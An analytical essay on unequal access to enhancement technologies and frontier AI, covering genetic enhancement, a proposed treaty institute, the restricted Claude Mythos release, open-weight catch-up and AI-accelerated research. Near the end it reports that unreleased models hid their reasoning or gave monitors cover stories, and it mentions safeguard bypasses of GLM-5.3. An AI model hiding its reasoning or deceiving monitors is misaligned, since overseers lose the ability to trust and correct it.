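In *Remaking Eden* (1997), the molecular biologist Lee Silver imagined the United States in 2350. A tenth of the population, the "GenRich", carry engineered genes and run business, science and the media. The rest, the "Naturals", do low-paid work. GenRich parents pressure their children not to marry Naturals, and the two groups eventually become separate species.

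The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights depend on the belief that all people share some essential human nature. He worried that this belief might not survive if genetic engineering made some people superior to others.

Their fears can be combined into one argument:

1. Rich families will get genetic enhancements long before other families can.
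2. The enhanced will use their advantage at everyone else's expense.
3. They will pass on a growing advantage to their descendants.
4. Once the gap is large enough, they will stop treating other people as equals.
5. It is therefore wrong to let the rich have enhancements that others can't have.

Prices in 2026 suggest that rich families will go first, but we can't tell from them how long others must wait. The philosopher Allen Buchanan, in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), argues that governments have good reasons to spread enhancements that make people more productive, as they did with schooling and vaccines. More capable citizens produce more and pay more tax. Some governments already pay for IVF, and Nucleus's announced price is less than American public schools spend on one pupil in a year.

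This is a good reply for as long as governments need productive citizens. It is weaker when parents reject embryo selection on moral or religious grounds, since their children would go without it even if it were free.

Buchanan also denies that enhancements mostly help some people at others' expense. Height is largely *positional*, since if every child grew 2.5 cm taller, none would gain an edge in basketball. But resistance to infection also protects others, because people who don't catch a disease can't pass it on. Some abilities, such as literacy, become more valuable as they spread, since being able to write is more useful when other people can read.

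Greater intelligence can give a person an advantage over others, and it can also benefit society. A cleverer applicant may take somebody else's place at university and later invent something that benefits everyone, but parents may care more about the university place. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) argues that companies such as Herasight pressure parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life.

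An enhancement that greatly benefits society can still harm people who don't have it. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane (2009), in *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation*, imagine that most people get enhancements that let them work together in new, more complex and very productive ways. The rest can't keep up and become in effect "the newly disabled". They need not be poor, or less able than before. They suffer because the majority has reorganised society around abilities they lack, much as a courthouse without a ramp excludes someone who uses a wheelchair. I think this is a more serious danger than competition for university places, because it can happen even if nobody wants to beat anyone else.

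The philosopher Robert Sparrow gives a reason to doubt that an early advantage would keep growing. In *Yesterday's Child* (2019), he argues that if the technology keeps improving, each new cohort of children will have better enhancements than the last. Older cohorts can't upgrade, because their parents chose their enhancements at the embryo stage. A 25-year-old whose parents bought the best enhancements available may have to compete for jobs with younger applicants who have better ones. Sparrow regards this as an objection to enhancement, since it would turn people into something like outdated products.

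Obsolescence would help latecomers, but perhaps not enough to end a family's lead. Suppose a rich family gains 7 points in one generation, and a better technology then offers everyone 15. A newcomer's child would gain 15 points. If the rich family married out and didn't select again, its next child would keep only 3.5 points and fall behind. If it married out but bought the new technology, its child would have 18.5 points, and the family's lead would shrink by half. If it married only its equals, the lead wouldn't shrink at all. The outcome therefore depends on whether latecomers get the new version at the same time as the rich.

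In a 2009 essay on paternalism, the philosopher Daniel Wikler considers how cognitive enhancement could threaten equal rights. Most societies let competent adults manage their own money and medical care but restrict the choices of people whose mental abilities fall below some threshold. The threshold depends partly on how difficult the society's ordinary tasks are. If most people became much more intelligent, they might create contracts and financial products too complicated for anyone else to use safely. Wikler asks whether the reasoning that people of normal intelligence use today to restrict others' choices would then justify limiting the rights of the unenhanced.

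One possible answer is that the enhanced majority should keep essential tasks simple enough for everyone. This would be a burden on them, as paying for ramps and lifts is. But it isn't obvious how much of a burden they should accept, and a society might refuse to give up large gains for a small minority. Wikler's question also applies most naturally to a society in which most people are enhanced. Silver's GenRich are only a tenth of the population, so they would have to impose their standards on the other nine tenths.

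Buchanan argues that the enhanced would have no claim to a higher moral status. He thinks people have equal basic rights because they can all reason about how to act and answer for what they do. Anyone with enough of this ability has full rights, and having more of it doesn't bring additional ones. This seems right, since we don't usually think a brilliant person has a stronger right to life than an average one. But the argument is less reassuring about how the enhanced would behave, because people have often denied rights to others who were no less able, and an enhanced elite with enough power could do the same.

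The philosopher John K. Davis argues, most fully in *New Methuselahs* (2018), that even if some people have to go without life extension, this alone doesn't justify banning it. People who couldn't afford it might find their own deaths harder to bear if they knew that others were living much longer. But a ban would take decades of life from those who could afford it and give the rest no extra years. Davis argues that this loss is usually far greater than the added distress.

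This is persuasive as long as the long-lived don't harm anyone else. A dictator who lived to 200 could do enormous harm, and people whose wealth kept growing for an extra century might gain power over those without life extension. But a society could deal with many of these harms through term limits or taxes, without preventing life extension.

### The Global Institute for Justice in Innovation

Buchanan, the legal scholar Tony Cole and the political scientist Robert Keohane also reject prohibition, for more practical reasons. Nobody can reliably predict which inventions will make society less just, and research that one country bans tends to move to another. They would rather make useful inventions spread faster, and propose a treaty organisation, the Global Institute for Justice in Innovation, to do so.

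The Institute would deal with any invention whose slow spread worsened extreme deprivation, excluded people from important kinds of cooperation or gave others seriously unjust political power. The proposal's examples include treatments that lengthen healthy life and drugs that improve thinking.

Some of its work would consist of rewards. The Institute could give prizes and grants for inventions that promote justice, extend their patents and honour companies that spread their products especially widely. Its main power would be to authorise the kind of compulsory licence that countries have used for generic medicines. It would use this power as a last resort, in stages:

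1. The Institute puts an invention that is spreading too slowly on a watchlist and tells its owner privately.
2. If nothing improves, it publicly warns the owner.
3. Its head proposes a licence for a particular country and period, and accepts comments for perhaps 45 to 60 days.
4. An Assembly votes on the proposal.
5. The country decides whether to use the authorisation.

Chosen manufacturers would get the licence free or for a nominal fee, probably for one to ten years. The original owner would keep its rights in every other country. Some inventions spread slowly because they aren't very useful, so the Institute would act only if a high price was holding the invention back.

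Buchanan, Cole and Keohane expect that the Institute would rarely need to issue licences, because a company that knew it might lose its monopoly in a country could keep it by lowering the price first.

The owner would also receive compensation. If the Institute paid nothing, companies would have less reason to invent things for poor countries, and rich countries would never join. If it paid the full value of the monopoly, it would run out of money and encourage the high prices it was meant to prevent. Buchanan and colleagues suggest a fair price in between, above the usual royalties of 2% to 5% for compulsory licences. Member states would fund the payments according to their means, and the Institute would pay the owner directly, because a royalty on each sale would raise the product's price.

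The Assembly might have 32 members, with eight each from industrialised countries, developing countries, charities and similar organisations, and companies that own patents. An immediate licence would need a supermajority overall and a majority in three of the four groups. The companies couldn't block a licence alone, but they could if most of the industrialised countries joined them, even though developing countries and charities hold half the seats. The Assembly might relax this rule after a year's delay, so that opponents could slow a decision but not necessarily stop it.

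Rich countries would have a few reasons to join. Faster diffusion could help the world economy, and supporting the Institute would be a cheap way to show goodwill. Their companies would get a say in decisions that individual governments now make alone. A company accused of overcharging could defend itself before a respected body instead of in the newspapers, where drug companies fared badly over the price of HIV medicines.

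The philosopher Thomas Pogge had suggested a voluntary alternative, in which a drug company could give up its monopoly on a medicine and receive public money in proportion to how much the medicine reduced disease. Buchanan and colleagues doubt that companies would choose this, because it is hard to measure how much one drug has improved the world's health and governments might not keep paying. In 1970 the United Nations called on rich countries to give 0.7% of their national product in aid, but almost 40 years later only five small European countries gave more than that. The Institute would need less money, because it would rely largely on the threat of a licence.

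Papaioannou (2012), in *Innovation and Development in Search of a Political Theory of Justice*, objects to the Institute partly because it still relies on profit to motivate inventors, although people also invent things to achieve something or meet a need. That may be so, but an organisation that had to pay for expensive clinical trials couldn't rely on those motives alone.

His practical objections are harder to answer. Companies spend millions lobbying governments to protect their profits, and powerful states would support the Institute only on their own terms. The proposal is partly modelled on the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund, which he regards as places where rich and poor countries fight over their interests. It includes penalties for states or companies that threaten a country for using a licence, but these would work only if powerful members accepted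 them, and any member could leave. Seventeen years after the proposal, no such institute exists.

The Institute could also do little about embryo selection as it is sold today. A free licence might make the scores cheaper, but IVF would still require clinics and trained staff. If unequal access to selection became a serious injustice, public funding for IVF would probably help more than overriding patents.

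### What carries over to AI

Compulsory licences would be harder to use for AI than for medicines, because the legal right to copy a closed model doesn't help much without its secret parameters. Buchanan and colleagues allow extra payments to owners whose secret knowledge is needed to make a licensed product, but a developer that expected to earn far more by keeping its secret would probably refuse such a payment.

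Speed is another problem. Watchlists, warnings, comments and a vote at an annual meeting could easily take more than a year. By then the model might be obsolete, and a cheaper one might match it. An institution that wanted to reduce inequality in AI access would need standing rules, such as a maximum delay between a developer's first use of a capability and its sale to others.

A licence limited to one country would also be hard to enforce, since copying a model's parameters across borders is much easier than smuggling large quantities of pills. And unlike most medicines, a powerful AI model may enable some users to harm others, so the case for spreading it must account for that harm as well as the unfairness of restricting access.

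The philosophical arguments apply better to AI. Buchanan's point that many benefits aren't positional holds for AI too. But if most companies reorganised their work around people who each direct a hundred AI agents, someone with no agents could become unemployable without losing any ability. Wikler's worry also applies, because if only an AI system could follow laws and contracts, people without a good system would be unable to manage their own affairs.

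Buchanan's hope that governments will spread enhancements may apply less well to AI. A government that no longer depended on its citizens' work would have less economic reason to make them more capable, though voters could still demand that it do so.

Sparrow's point about obsolescence also applies differently to AI. A person can't exchange the genes chosen for them as an embryo, but an AI user can switch to a better model the day it goes on sale, so early users don't get stuck with old technology. People who can afford the newest model this year will probably be able to afford the newest one next year. Their advantage could last as long as their wealth does, and their children could inherit it without any genetic enhancement.

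The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz consider what might happen if people could use AI and related technology to enhance their minds. Human intelligence now varies within a fairly narrow range, but if people could buy more of it, the richest might become orders of magnitude more productive than the rest. They would also have a strong incentive to keep buying, because otherwise other rich people could overtake them. Everyone else would have to rely on technology in the public domain, which would lag further behind the best technology as progress sped up. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that the enhanced might eventually differ so much from other people that they would in effect be a separate species.

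This resembles Silver's prediction, but it could happen much faster, because nobody would have to wait for children to grow up. It is also more speculative, since no existing product comes close to making a person orders of magnitude more intelligent. Korinek and Stiglitz don't think the outcome is inevitable. They compare enhancement with healthcare, which some countries treat as a right and others distribute largely by ability to pay, and expect that societies could differ in the same way over who gets enhanced.

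## Claude Mythos: an AI model released to a chosen few

On 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its best model yet at writing software. The same skill made the model very good at finding flaws in existing software and working out how to attack them. Anthropic gave access only to organisations it had chosen, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and the public couldn't buy access at any price.

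### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself. The others were Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. It also promised up to $100 million in credits, so the cost probably deterred few of the chosen organisations.

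On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way favours very large organisations, even if nobody intends to favour the rich.

On 9 June, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on sale to the public with safeguards that block requests for dangerous help with hacking or biology. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. The US government restricted both models three days later and lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

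Anthropic still divides access this way. Cybersecurity teams and life scientists can apply to use the latest version, Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic decides who qualifies. Everyone else can use Fable 5.2, the same model with stronger safeguards. *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices starting at $8 and $40 per million tokens, less than a third of what Mythos Preview cost.

### What the government ordered

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular firm that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before it could provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The government didn't order Anthropic to switch the models off, and Americans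 could in principle have kept using them. But the order took effect immediately and Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. They had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. 9to5Mac cites reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the Treasury Secretary. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration felt that Anthropic hadn't taken the problem seriously. Anthropic replies in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but Commerce's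 letter gave no details of the danger.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce relied partly on a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told the Miami Herald that the department had never used this power before. Commerce also cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, although its order covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown points out that in three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had concluded that remote use of software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a Fable user receives the model's answers but not its code or parameters. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the controls.

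On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an approved list. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. 9to5Mac, citing Semafor, reports that more than 100 American organisations were on it. The public got Fable 5 back on 1 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. For a few days, customers of both companies needed the government's approval as well as the developer's to use the newest models.

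### Who kept access

Some early partners never lost access to Mythos Preview. Commerce hadn't mentioned the model in the order, according to National Technology News' *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access*. Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos confirmed that they still had access, and OODA Loop's *Early Users of Anthropic Mythos Still Have Access After US Order* relays a Bloomberg report that banks and other technology firms did too. The public, which had never been able to use Mythos Preview, lost access to Fable 5.

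Foreign organisations could fare worse. Anthropic had invited ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, to join Glasswing, but told it after the order that it would not get access. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* notes that nobody outside Anthropic knew how it was deciding who could keep the preview. ENISA, a public body that defends other people's systems, was excluded because of an American export rule, not because it lacked money or good purposes.

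### What the early users found

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

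Most of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the model, but outside experts checked part of a separate scan. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, examined 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real but only 62% were serious. If the rest are similar, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

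Repairs took much longer. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. So few were fixed partly because many reports were recent, but some maintainers also asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

### Protection for outsiders and private advantage

A few organisations' early access can protect everyone else. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, everyone who installs the update is safer. The same is true of wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that could have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website.

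Other benefits stay with the partners. One bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, a benefit that customers of other banks did not share. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so a better way to find flaws could help them win business from competitors. Mythos Preview was also good at ordinary programming, so a partner could have gained a lead outside security. However, Anthropic provided the model for defensive work, and its published examples all concern security, so this wider commercial advantage is plausible but undocumented.

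Any such advantage from the model itself lasted only nine weeks, until Fable 5 went on sale. The restricted and public versions now perform almost equally well where Fable's safeguards rarely intervene. On one test of scientific research, Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scores 74.6%. Approved users keep a much larger advantage in the areas the safeguards block. That advantage may be worth a good deal to a drug company or a security firm.

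Even a security fix can put outsiders at risk, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Researchers at Epoch AI gave an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. If AI leads defenders to publish many more fixes, people who update late could become less safe.

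There are some signs that early access led to more early access. Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos 5 from among the Glasswing partners. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a standard for judging how serious it is when someone bypasses a model's safeguards. If governments adopt the standard, these companies will have helped decide when the public loses access to a model. But they were powerful before they used Mythos and would probably have had a say anyway, so this is weak evidence of compounding.

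### The arguments over a limited release

The best argument for restricting Mythos Preview is that Anthropic could give more people access later but couldn't undo an attack. In May, Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. A limited release gave defenders time to repair software before attackers had the same tools.

That time was useful only to defenders who had access or who depended on software that a partner fixed. A hospital with its own badly written software gained little from the head start. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but only about 200 organisations were in the programme by June. Anthropic offered other customers tools based on weaker models, and those tools had fixed more than 2,100 flaws by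 late May.

Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, objects more generally to what he calls a "permissioned frontier". In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, but he objects that a few private companies now decide who can do research with the best models, and on what. He cites an Anthropic policy that could have secretly made its AI's answers worse for users who appeared to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism, but Konwinski thinks the company should never have assumed that the decision was its to make.

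He also argues that secrecy makes AI less safe, because outside researchers find mistakes that a company misses. Amazon's discovery of a way around Fable's safeguards partly supports this, though Amazon is not an independent academic lab. He proposes a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, with its own computers and access to the best models.

This would help scientists, but somebody would still have to decide which members of the commons could use a model that can break into computers. The objection to private control is strongest in the least dangerous cases, such as when a company hinders a competitor's research. For hacking tools, the better complaint is that Anthropic and the Commerce Department made important choices without public criteria or a right of appeal. Anthropic partly agrees. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*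 (2026) supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

### How soon others caught up

On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. At least one competitor was already close. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that two models in April, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever observed. By June, GPT-5.5 was available to the public.

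Open-weight models matter more for the defenders' head start, because a developer can't withdraw a model or monitor its use once people have downloaded it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the institute's tests of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged the two models similar at hacking.

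AISI then tested GLM-5.2 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but delayed releasing its parameters by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8% on one benchmark) but much worse at exploiting them (54.4% against 78.0% on another), as eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports.

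In late September, Anthropic announced that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's had arrived. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests. Those given access to Mythos Preview had kept their head start over anyone willing to download a model for less than six months.

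Epoch AI's estimate suggests that GLM-5.3 hadn't fully caught up with Mythos Preview. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, combines several hacking tests into one score. Counting back six to seven months from GLM-5.3's release in August puts it level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. This is compatible with Anthropic's account, since a model can build dangerous attacks without being as good at it as Mythos.

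The lag in general ability is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on a broad index. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its parameters came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind because no better open model had appeared.

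| Source | Ability | Open-weight models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking | Released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Average, reported October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Average, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
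| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo, best American model, same date | 6 months |

These tests differ too much to establish a trend, but in none of them is the best recent open model more than seven months behind. That leaves little time to repair software. By convention, people who find a flaw give the software's owner 90 days to fix it before they publish the details, so a six-month lead allows about two rounds of discovery and repair. Raschka cautions that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true lag longer.

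### The access effect and the performance effect

Followers have kept reaching the leaders' old level within months, while the leaders have kept advancing. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how both can happen. As chips improve and researchers find more efficient methods, training a model to a given level of capability costs less, so more developers can afford to reach that level (the *access effect*). But each developer can also train a better model for the same money (the *performance effect*), and the biggest spenders reach new levels first.

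Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and the cost of matching it falls tenfold every two years. A follower with $100 million can match it after two years. By then, a leader that still spends $1 billion can train a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start, so the follower remains two years behind. If the leader instead increases its budget tenfold over those two years, the follower will need another four years to match the leader's new model.

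The access effect is strong when methods spread and anyone can rent the necessary computers. It is even stronger when followers can train their models on a better model's answers (*distillation*). Restricting a model to 200 organisations makes distillation harder and also keeps the model away from attackers. The performance effect lasts as long as leaders keep outspending followers and extra computing power keeps producing useful new abilities.

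Spending shows no sign of slowing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Yet China produces the best open-weight model and is only months behind the United States. National totals don't show how much computing power any one company has, but a sevenfold difference evidently doesn't have to put a country years behind.

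### Why small models might catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) predict in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that even much larger budgets will eventually buy little advantage. Their argument depends on diminishing returns. Researchers measure a language model's *loss*, which is lower the better it predicts text, and find that it falls with computing power roughly as

loss = E + k × C^(−α).

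C is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods, and k and α are constants. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computing power, so only the second term can be reduced.

Suppose that α is 0.15 and a leader always has 100 times as much computing power as a follower. The leader's reducible loss is then always half the follower's. If the follower starts at 0.40 and the leader at 0.20, the difference is 0.20. Once both have 10,000 times as much computing power as before, they are at about 0.10 and 0.05, and the difference is 0.05. The difference can't exceed the follower's reducible loss, so it must eventually approach zero even if the leader's budget grows faster.

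This argument is convincing for a fixed task where performance has a ceiling. If a cheap model diagnoses a disease correctly 99.5% of the time, a patient gains little from one that is right 99.8% of the time. The argument is less convincing when the leading developer has better training data or secret methods, because it then gets better results from the same computing power. And in a competitive use such as a lawsuit, a small difference may be enough to win.

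On long tasks, a leader can keep a large advantage even when both models rarely make mistakes, because its error rate can stay at half the follower's. On a 100-step job where any mistake causes failure, a follower that errs on 1% of steps succeeds 37% of the time, and a leader that errs on 0.5% succeeds 61% of the time. If both become 100 times more reliable, they succeed at this job 99% of the time or more, and the gap nearly disappears. But on a 10,000-step job, their success rates are again 37% and 61%. Whether small models catch up therefore depends on whether valuable tasks stay the same length or keep getting longer.

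The hacking results fit this pattern. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short tasks and nearly seven months behind on its 32-step attack. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but not at exploiting them, which usually takes more steps. Two models from one company are weak evidence, but they suggest that followers catch up first on shorter tasks.

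## Models that AI companies keep for their own use

Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos before the Glasswing partners did, and the partners used it before the public could. A developer always gets its model first, without having to pay for access or ask anyone's permission. If it keeps the model internal, outsiders may not know what capabilities they lack.

By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than any they sold, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. Some of these models' capabilities are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds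 of other proofs.

Many employees no longer believe that their companies can safely release their strongest models. Sources told Mills that these models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or gave human monitors a cover story. Some employees would keep future frontier models inside the companies and sell outsiders only specific products built on them, while others would stop training new models.

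OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Anthropic is right that a model kept internal can still be dangerous. Mills attributes a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to unreleased models.

The sources are anonymous, and Mills gives no measure of the gap. But Anthropic's test scores also suggest that internal models matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The acceleration is clear only on a chart that includes the internal models.

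### How a model speeds up work on its successor

AI companies improve their models largely by trial and error. A researcher thinks of a better way to train a model, writes the code, runs an experiment and decides whether the result is worth using. AI agents now do much of this work. If they help the company find better methods sooner, its next model will be more capable and can do more of the work of building the model after that. Researchers call this loop *recursive self-improvement*, especially when people play little part in it.

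Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, and the company's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did a few years ago, according to Scientific American. Coding is only part of research, so research hasn't necessarily sped up eightfold. Kwa (2026), of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, calculates that coding agents have still more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as valuable as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

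Doubling researchers' output wouldn't double the pace of AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why with a simple model. A company can improve its AI by using more computing power in training or by using that power more efficiently. If the two have contributed equally and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency must improve three times as fast as before to double the overall pace, because (1 + 3) / (1 + 1) = 2.

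Finding more efficient methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If they matter equally, then

pace of efficiency gains ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

With the same computers, a company would need nine times the labour to find improvements three times as fast. Cotra estimates four to nine times, then raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times, surprisingly close to Cotra's final figure, though people are often poor judges of how much a tool helps them.

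### Anthropic at twice its old pace

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined benchmark index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years' worth of progress in one year. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes had more influence in late 2025.

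The estimate is fairly fragile. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old rate, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. The estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks, so progress on messier work could be slower.

Outsiders can't check the rest of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers, so it evidently thinks its rivals would gain something from knowing how its research works.

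Anthropic has its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra, it is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its public August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

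Cotra reports that Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it might soon meet the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had done so. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks the observed acceleration was enough. The data aren't precise enough to show whether the true figure is 1.9 or 2. The amended filing is useful mainly as a forecast from people who have seen the unreleased models.

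OpenAI measured how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these estimates:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. These percentages don't show how fast OpenAI's models are improving, because the work that agents can't do may delay everything else. If AI did 80% of a project ten times as fast and the rest took as long as before, the whole project would go only 3.6 times as fast.

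OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) makes the same point less formally. The company said it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But it warned that research has many potential bottlenecks and that people still choose which ideas to pursue.

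### What could slow the loop

Computing power is the most obvious limit. Agents can propose a thousand experiments in a day, but the company may have enough chips to run only a few of them. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more chips for their experiments. In Tadepalli's version of the model above, labour has an exponent of 0.55 and computing power 0.45. Tripling the pace of discovery then takes 7.4 times the labour if computing power stays the same, but only three times as much of each if they grow together.

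Tadepalli concludes that AI itself accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, but infers this from the company's incentives because outsiders don't know how its computing power for experiments has changed. If this is right, rivals with enough money can buy part of what the leader has, and governments can slow the loop by restricting chips.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted that analysis too. Extrapolating the current acceleration gives superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year, but the extrapolation relies on one year of data with wide error bars. Cotra's own model also suggests caution, because each new improvement takes more work to find than the last, so AI's help must keep growing just to maintain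 the faster pace.

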